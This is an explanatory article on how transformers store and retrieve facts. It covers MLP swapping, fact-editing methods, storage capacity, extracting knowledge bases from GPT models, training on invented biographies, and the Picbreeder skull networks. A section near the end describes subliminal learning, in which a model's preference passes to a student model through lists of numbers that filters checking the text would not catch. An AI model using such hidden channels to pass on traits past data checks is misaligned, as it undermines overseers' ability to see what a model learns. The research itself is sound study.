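The researchers had to change the standard design to get transformers that passed. They removed the connection that carries a vector past the attention layer unchanged, and they fixed some of the attention weights so that attention could only pass vectors on. Under a looser test, which only required 99% accuracy on the original facts, transformers with MLPs of the same size stored 2 to 8 times as many facts, some of them apparently in attention. Nothing in the standard design confines the facts to the MLP, which is the part to be replaced.

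### Replacing the whole store

If a transformer can use any store with the right format, people can change its facts by replacing the store. Garcia and colleagues call this MLP swapping. They tested it on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, with 16 wordings for each, such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". A one-layer transformer learned to use a frozen fact store for the authors and a small trained component for the rest of the sentence. The researchers then gave some of the books new authors, trained a new MLP to store the full updated list, and replaced the old MLP with it, leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged.

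They compared swapping with ROME and two later editing methods. MEMIT calculates many edits together, and AlphaEdit also tries to confine its changes to directions that don't affect the facts it should preserve. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the edited facts, on new wordings of those facts, and on the facts that should stay the same. A perfect editor would score 1.

| Method | 2% of facts edited | 5% edited | 10% edited |
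|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping, with trained MLPs | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.924 | 0.794 | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.729 | 0.179 | 0.005 |
| ROME | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

At 10%, ROME got 83% of the edited facts right but kept only 0.1% of the other facts. MEMIT kept 99.5% of the other facts but made hardly any of the edits. AlphaEdit made about half of the edits and kept 77% of the other facts. Swapping made almost no mistakes of either kind, and the model's perplexity on the rest of the text rose by only 2%.

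The MLPs in this table were trained by gradient descent, so the result shows that a store can be replaceable but doesn't show that people can write one by hand. Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with data-dependent MLPs, which needed 1,024 neurons instead of 512 to work properly. Swapping then scored above 0.98 with up to 10% of the facts edited, compared with 0.847 for the best alternative at 10%. Perplexity on the rest of the text rose by less than 11%.

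The comparison favours swapping because it starts from the complete list of facts. To change 1,638 authors, the researchers also needed the other 14,746 so they could write them all again. Editing methods exist for cases where nobody has that list, as with a pretrained language model. Swapping avoids cross-talk between old and new facts because it replaces the old store instead of changing it.

Writing a fact store by hand resembles van Melle's replacement of MYCIN's medical rules with rules about a Pontiac's horn. The transformer around the store acts as the inference engine, and it works with facts it never saw in training. However, the researchers trained the transformer to use a replaceable store, whereas nobody had designed MYCIN's engine to work with rules about cars.

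The task also leaves out much of what makes factual recall hard to decode. Each book title was a single token, so the model never had to combine tokens into a name, as it would with "Michael" and "Jordan". The task had only one relation, and each book had one author. The vectors for titles and authors stayed fixed, so the researchers knew every key and value before they wrote the store.

### How much trained models store, and where

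Measurements of ordinary training give some idea of how good a handmade store would have to be. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies, each giving a person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the facts were almost all random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did. After the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, they held about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

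Later estimates vary with the task. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random sequences of tokens. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used random facts with a subject, a relation and an object, and tuned the training much more thoroughly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports the lowest estimate, from a test with random labels.

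| Source | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, each fact seen 100 times | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | About 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, 1,560 or more | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

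These figures describe whole models, so they can't be compared directly with the sizes of separate MLPs. But if a trained MLP held 2 bits per parameter, a handmade one 6 to 10 times larger that stored the same facts would hold 0.2 to 0.33 bits per parameter, which is wasteful but still usable.

Storage capacity also doesn't depend much on fine detail in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each weight to 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, although rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The content of the training text made a larger difference. When only one token in eight came from useful text and the rest was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge.

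Newer models do not seem to store more facts per parameter than older ones. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts of varying obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

None of this shows that the facts are in the MLPs. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored close to 2 bits per parameter even without MLPs, and Nichani and colleagues proved that attention weights can hold the facts instead.

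Facts can also be stored in the embeddings, the vectors that initially represent a model's tokens, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. The embedding for Jordan could be a combination of the vectors for basketball, the Chicago Bulls and the number 23. The MLP then only has to select the part that fits the relation in the question. The researchers proved that a small MLP is enough for this, and found that small transformers learned such solutions from random facts. When they gave the subjects of new facts suitable embeddings, a trained MLP answered correctly without retraining.

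Basareh and colleagues' largest network must have done something similar. It memorised 49,920 random facts about 16,640 subjects, or about 700,000 bits, with only 4,617 parameters outside the embeddings. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold fewer than 150,000 bits, so most of the information must have been in the embeddings, which made up 99% of the parameters. With fewer embeddings, the rest of the network had to grow. When the researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the subjects from 9,216 to 96, the vectors needed about 45 numbers instead of 6.

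Replacing the MLP in Garcia and colleagues' transformer changes all its facts, but copying the MLP from one of Ravfogel and colleagues' networks would transfer none of that network's facts. The difference comes from what the designers or the training process left free to change. In a large language model, a name usually takes several tokens, so no single embedding can hold everything about a person. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a vector holding this information may instead form in intermediate layers. Geva and colleagues observed something similar, with early MLPs adding many attributes at the end of a subject's name.

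### Whether trained MLPs work this way

The recipe came from the theory of associative memory, not from taking a trained network apart. Researchers such as Kohonen and Hopfield developed that theory in the 1970s and 1980s. Studies of pretrained models helped set the goal by suggesting that MLPs hold facts and that the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of weights, but they didn't supply the random matrices, the squared overlap or the formula for $B$.

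To test whether the theory worked on vectors from a real language model, Garcia and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through Qwen3-0.6B. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the MLP in one of its middle layers and used them as keys and values. Their whitened MLPs recalled 98% of up to 16,384 such pairs, and the number of weights grew as the theory predicted. The method can therefore work even though real vectors are crowded. But the values came from Qwen's own MLP, and the researchers didn't put the new MLP back into Qwen. Their transformer test used a single layer, and they trained the rest of that layer around the new MLP.

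Garcia and colleagues prove one claim about trained MLPs, that any MLP is exactly a Hebbian memory of its stored examples after whitening. At first this looks like a way to decode a trained network, since a memory is a sum of facts that one could hope to read off.

The proof is short. Write the MLP as $B\phi(x)$, choose some inputs $x_1,\dots,x_F$, and run the MLP on them to get the outputs $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$. Then store these pairs in a memory by multiplying each output by its featurised input and averaging:

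$$\frac1F\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)^{T} = B\,\hat\Sigma, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1F\sum_i\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{T}$$

Whitening multiplies this by the inverse of $\hat\Sigma$, which leaves $B$, so the memory gives the same output as the MLP for every input. The only condition is that the chosen inputs are varied enough for $\hat\Sigma$ to have an inverse.

The proof places no other restriction on the inputs, which could be the vectors for 1,500 athletes or random noise. For example, the two-weight network for Jordan, James and Phelps had weights (1, √3), so it outputs 1 for the input (1, 0) and √3 for the input (0, 1). A whitened memory of these two input-output pairs has exactly the same weights, even though (0, 1) doesn't represent any of the three athletes and the pairs don't include James or Phelps.

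The theorem therefore shows that an MLP can be rewritten as a memory of almost any sufficiently varied list, but it doesn't show which list, if any, training stored in it. Finding Jordan's sport this way requires already having Jordan's key, and anyone with the key could get the answer by running the MLP on it.

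## Training a new model on the facts read out

Running a model is also the easiest way to get its facts. Someone who wants a second model with the same knowledge could ask the first one about everything, write down the answers and train a new network on them, without looking at any weights. The written answers are already an external copy of the facts. Training a new model to use them is harder, because networks trained on the same facts can end up very different.

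### Asking a model for everything it knows

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, extracted a very large list of this kind, called GPTKB, from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their program starts by asking the model for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Bush, affiliation, MIT). The model then picks out the objects that are names, and the program asks about each one in the same way. Starting from Bush, this process reaches Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three.

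Names caused much of the trouble. "Munich" is both a city and a Steven Spielberg film, and a program that goes by names alone mixes up their facts. It also counts "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" as separate places. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, dealt with this in GPTKB 2.0, which they extracted mainly from GPT-5.1. Each entry has its own number and a short description, and the program adds entries in four steps:

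1. It asks GPT-5.1 for facts about an existing entry, giving both the name and the description, so that a question about the city doesn't return the cast of the film.
2. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, decides whether each object is a name or a plain value. "01099" is a postcode in a fact about Dresden, but a band in a fact about one of its members.
3. The program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names, and GPT-5-mini decides whether the new name refers to any of them. If "Munich" comes up as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, it doesn't match the capital of Bavaria.
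4. If nothing matches, GPT-5.1 writes a description for the new entry. After a second comparison, this time with entries that have exactly the same name, the program adds the entry and later asks about it in turn.

A version that relied on names alone listed 365 members of the eurozone. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the real number is 21.

The table compares GPTKB 2.0 with the original and with a version that Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extracted from GPT-4.1 and described in *GPTKB v1.5*.

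| Version | Model | Facts | Entities | Time | Cost | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 | 31% | 7% |
| 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 | 92.8% | 0.5% |

The last two columns come from automatic checks of 1,000 facts per version against web search results. Most of the remaining facts were plausible but unconfirmed. People also checked 200 facts from GPTKB 2.0 and found 94.5% true and 2% false.

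Those figures depend on the judge being shown a description of each subject. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) repeated the automatic check in *GPTKB 2.0* without the descriptions, the share of facts judged true fell to 80% and the share judged false rose to 7.7%. Earlier versions had no such descriptions, so 80% is probably the fairer figure to compare with their 75.5% and 31%. As with "jordan" the player and "jordan" the country, a three-part fact isn't a complete statement until the reader knows which thing its name refers to.

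The extraction cost about a fiftieth of a cent per fact, whereas SACON took roughly four hours of work for each of its 170 rules. Questioning a model avoids the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, but only because somebody has already trained that model on text containing the knowledge.

### How well the list matches the model

The percentages in the table measure whether the facts are true, not whether the model knows them. A faithful copy would include the model's mistakes. In one of Hu and colleagues' comparisons, a GPT model and a Llama model both gave the wrong birth date for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The list should keep such an error if the model makes it every time, and leave it out if it was a slip.

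Repeating the extraction is a better test of the match. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) limited the method to narrow topics so that it could run until it found no new names. On ancient Babylon, ten runs of GPT-4.1-mini with identical settings found about 1,670 entities each. On average, two runs shared only a third of their combined entities by exact name. When near-matches in meaning also counted, about 58% of the entities in one run had a counterpart in another. Runs agreed more on famous entities than on obscure ones.

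Some models never finished. After 96 hours on Babylon, Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 entities, most of them invented or off topic. One was Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. It is hard to separate such a model's knowledge from its inventions.

The list also inherits the one-way retrieval that Chughtai and colleagues found inside a model. Of 318,000 facts about spouses in the original GPTKB, only 8,000 also appeared in reverse. One Prolog rule can add all the missing reversed facts to a written list, but a network would have to learn each one.

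*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "epistemic twin" for a comprehensive approximation of a model's knowledge in symbolic form. GPTKB 2.0 is a good approximation for well-known subjects, and anyone can download it and query it as a database. Nobody knows how much of GPT-5.1's knowledge it leaves out, but Hu and colleagues expect that many obscure facts are missing.

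### Text that a model can recite but not use

To put these facts into a new network, someone would have to write them out as text and train the network on it. Experiments with invented facts suggest that this would fail if the text stated each fact in just one clear sentence, even if training repeated the text until the network had learned it.

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li studied whether a model can use what it has memorised. They used invented biographies of 100,000 people, of the same kind they later used to measure how many bits a model can store. In the basic version, each person had one biography, which gave six facts in six sentences, always in the same order. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

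They trained a model with 124 million parameters only on these biographies, until it predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?", and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half. It answered 9.7% of these correctly, even though it had memorised everyone's biography and been trained on tens of thousands of example answers.

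More repetition didn't help. A model with 682 million parameters, which went through the biographies 1,350 times, failed as well. Variety did help:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, worded differently, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
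| Five, with different wordings and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and fitted linear classifiers to their activations at six points in a biography, each just before one of the facts. In the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier trained to predict the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, it was right almost every time from the first point, when the model had read only the person's name.

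If we treat each model as an associative memory, both have stored the value "Meta Platforms", but under different keys. The key is Anya's name in the model trained on varied text, while in the other model it includes everything that comes before her employer in the biography, such as her birth date, university and major. A question that contains only her name doesn't supply that second key. This also explains why the second model did best on birth dates, at 33%, since they always came straight after the name.

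The classifiers read activations, so they show which words give access to a fact, not which weights store it. Still, their results suggest that lists like GPTKB could miss facts, because a model may recite a fact in the middle of a familiar text but show no sign of it when asked.

### Other people's biographies

What the model learned about one person also depended on how the text described other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they compared to celebrities, with five varied biographies each, while the original people still had one each. After practising only on questions about the celebrities, the model answered 86.8% of the questions about the original people, compared with 4.4% when the training text contained no celebrities. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

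A line about Anya in a Prolog file means the same thing whatever the file contains about other people. But a network apparently learns from the varied biographies to look facts up by name, and it then stores the facts about Anya in a way that suits this method.

Questions can have a similar effect if they come early enough in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the beginning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

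The training task matters too. A model that learned by filling in masked words did well on birth dates and majors but struggled with birth cities, even when the biographies were highly varied. "Bellevue" is easier to predict from the "WA" that follows it than from the name of someone born there, so the model learned to link the city to the state instead of to the person.

The practical lesson for someone with a list of facts is to rewrite every fact in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a small language model can do this, since it doesn't need to know the facts it rewrites. Five versions of everything in GPTKB 2.0 would come to about 190 million short sentences, a modest amount of text by current standards. Nobody could have worked out this method from the list alone, because the list is the same whether or not the method works. Allen-Zhu and Li discovered the failure by training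 models on different texts and comparing the results, and the probes then helped to explain it.

### What has to form before the facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to study what happens during training. They never trained a model on the same biography twice, and they tested each person's facts in wordings not used for that person in training, so the models could not answer by reciting training text.

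Learning went through three phases. The model first learned how common each answer was, for instance which universities came up most often. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at exactly the level an ideal model would reach using these frequencies alone. It began to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

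Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was building the attention part of its retrieval circuit during the plateau. When a model makes a wrong prediction about Anya's employer, training works backwards from the error to adjust the weights. If the model already attends to Anya's name, the correction reaches the layers that process her name. If its attention is spread over the rest of the sentence, most of the correction goes to the processing of unrelated words.

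To test this, they transplanted attention patterns from one model to another:

1. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different stages.
2. They started a new model from scratch and ran one of the saved copies on the same training text.
3. At every step, they made the new model use the saved copy's attention patterns instead of its own, while it learned everything else for itself.

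An attention pattern specifies only how much each position takes from every other position. It directs the new model's attention to "Anya Briar Forger" but doesn't supply her employer.

With patterns from the end of the plateau or later, the new model had no plateau and began learning facts about individuals almost immediately. Patterns from later in the plateau helped more than those from earlier in it. Patterns from very early in training, at 500 or 1,000 steps, were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended to words such as "works for", which help predict a common employer, and gave little attention to the name.

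The transplant replaces all the attention patterns at once, so it cannot show by itself that the retrieval circuit is what matters. Zucchet and colleagues also measured how much the model attended to the name just before stating a fact, and found that this rose throughout the plateau. They saw the same three phases in networks that use recurrence instead of attention, so the delay isn't peculiar to attention. Both kinds of network have to learn to carry information from the name to the answer.

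This is one of the few experiments in which researchers moved part of a mechanism from one network to another without moving the facts. The second network still had to acquire its own knowledge, but the transferred part greatly shortened the time this took.

### Uneven text, and facts that arrive late

Since the plateau is shorter with fewer people, Zucchet and colleagues tried mentioning some people more often than others. The person at rank $r$ appeared with a frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. Everyone appears equally often when $\alpha = 0$, while at $\alpha = 0.7$ the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people.

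When the text mentions some people more often than others, the model learns about the rare people slowly. The best results came from training on only some of the people until the model had learned how to look facts up, and then on everyone equally often. Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrities also gave the model an easier start, which may explain part of their benefit.

When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on biographies of new people, within a few hundred steps it lost much of what it had learned about the original people, before learning much about the new ones. Including some of the original biographies in the new text reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop.

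The attention patterns hardly changed during this time, so the model could still look facts up. A small MLP with no attention showed the same behaviour when it learned new pairs of keys and values. This suggests cross-talk in the MLPs, as in the two-weight network, where correcting the fact about Phelps erased the facts about Jordan and James. The problem arises partly because the trained model already gives confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data, and it has to unlearn those answers before it can learn the right ones.

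These were small models with purely random facts, and large models may have more room for new ones. But the result suggests that anyone who wants to add facts to a trained network should keep the list of facts it already stores. Swapping the MLP in Garcia and colleagues' transformer also required such a list.

### The same picture from two different networks

In all these experiments, different training led to different answers. But two networks can give the same answer to every possible question and still be very different inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with networks that each draw a single image.

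Such a network takes the coordinates of one pixel and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it for every pixel produces the picture. The picture therefore contains the network's complete content, whereas GPTKB may miss facts. Every neuron also has a value at each pixel, and displaying these values as pictures shows how the network builds up its output.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. Visitors saw 15 images, chose the ones they liked, and got a new set made by slightly altered copies of the networks that had produced their choices. They had no particular target, and over many generations one line of images turned into a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights and trained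 it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

The neurons in the Picbreeder network differ from those in the trained network. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns and shows no symmetry until the output. When Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time, some changes to the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or closed one eye, while every change to the trained network only distorted the skull.

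They call what they saw in the trained network a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because unconnected parts of the network handle what should be one idea, such as the two matching halves of the face. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent of it.

This is a clear negative result for anyone hoping to rebuild a network from its content. A complete list of inputs and outputs, together with the right architecture, produced a network that someone could copy but could hardly edit. Anyone who wanted a skull with its mouth open would have to start from the original network.

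### How far the skull generalises

Kumar and colleagues consider several objections. One is that the patterns might look messy only because individual neurons are the wrong thing to look at, as with the rotated codes (1, 1) and (1, −1). They therefore also examined the main directions in each layer's activations, and moved the weights in random directions instead of changing one weight at a time. The difference between the two networks remained.

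The cause is harder to identify. The Picbreeder network started small and grew through an evolutionary method called NEAT, while gradient descent trained a large network from the start. Picbreeder also had no fixed target, so the cause could be either the gradual growth or the lack of a target. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as targets and got much more bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters, though not that it is the only cause. Human taste may also have contributed, because visitors chose among altered copies, which favours networks that still draw something sensible after a small change.

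The networks are also tiny, and each learned one picture. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls might learn that they are all roughly symmetric. Kumar and colleagues see signs of fracturing in language models. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make that mistake, which could mean that it has one general method of adding or that it has more separate methods.

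In May 2026 a different group, which included Kumar, replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that can interpret images (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*). They ran this system for 2,000 sessions at a time, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The images were generally less varied than the ones people had bred, and the models tended to keep returning to a few favourites, but one line of images again led to a skull.

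Changing single weights in this skull's network altered the picture fairly smoothly, and it mostly still looked like a skull, but no weight neatly opened a mouth or closed an eye. The network's organisation seems to lie somewhere between those of the two earlier networks. This only weakly supports the idea that the search process matters. Earle and colleagues examined one skull, which was cruder than the original, and compared its network with the one that Kumar and colleagues had trained on the original skull, not with one trained to draw the new skull. The models also had instructions to aim for familiar objects, so the search wasn't free of goals.

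The skull experiment is also a limited guide to stored facts. The skull's symmetry is a rule that a network can either use or miss, but a list of 1,500 athletes' sports contains no such rule. The experiment is more relevant to what many facts have in common, such as the mechanism that maps a name to a sport. Training might produce one such mechanism or several partial ones, and nobody could tell which from the network's answers.

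### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

Text can also transfer something that isn't in its readable content. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy on those lists, which contained only numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

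The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof about small training steps, which the two-weight network can illustrate. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights, and training then changes the teacher's by $\Delta = (2, 1)$. The student now learns to copy the teacher's output for some unrelated input $x$. The two outputs differ by $\Delta\cdot x$, so gradient descent changes the student's weights by a small multiple of $(\Delta\cdot x)\,x$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

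$$(\Delta\cdot x)\,(x\cdot\Delta) = (\Delta\cdot x)^2 \ge 0$$

For the input (1, −1), the outputs differ by 1 and the student's weights move in the direction (1, −1), which has a positive overlap with (2, 1). No input can make the overlap negative, so training on any input moves the student partly in the teacher's direction or not at all. In a large network with different starting weights, the same weight can have a quite different function, so copying the teacher's numbers need not reproduce its other traits.

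A new model trained on text from an old one may learn more than the facts in it if the two models share a starting point, and checking the text for unwanted statements won't reveal the extra learning. If their starting points differ, the new model learns mostly what a reader could find in the text.

### What finished weights reveal about their making

A finished model contains some clues about how it was made. The shapes of its matrices show its architecture, and its facts give a rough idea of its training text. In the original GPTKB, mentions of years drop sharply after 2023, which matches GPT-4o-mini's cutoff date. It lists American nationality 119,000 times and Chinese 3,000 times, probably because the model learned mainly from English text. If a probe could find people's employers only after their universities and majors, that would suggest the training text always mentioned these facts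 in that order.

But such clues usually fit several training histories. Suppose a probe finds that a model can recall everyone's employer from the name alone. The training data may have included several varied biographies of each person. It may instead have included only one for each of them, along with either varied biographies of other people or questions mixed in from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li got good recall in all three ways. The finished weights also don't show whether the model spent a long time on a plateau during training, or which people appeared first in the training data.

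Starting weights are just as hard to recover, because training can reach the same final weights from many starting points, much as several sets of facts gave the two-weight network the weights (1, √3). Anyone who wants to know whether a trait could pass from one model to another through lists of numbers therefore needs a record of each model's starting weights. Zucchet and colleagues likewise needed copies of the model from the middle of training to study the plateau.

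Even complete records would only show what happened, not which parts were necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li learned that varied wording matters by training otherwise similar models without it. A developer with one successful model and a full log of its training could not have told whether the variety was necessary.

A builder who only wants the same answers doesn't need to know how the first model was trained, since any training procedure that makes the facts retrievable will do. Researchers have found such procedures for invented biographies by experiment. Reproducing the first model's internal arrangement is a much stricter goal, which matters to someone who has worked out which weights to edit in that model and hopes to make the same edit in the second. That person needs the starting weights and the training record as well as the list of facts.
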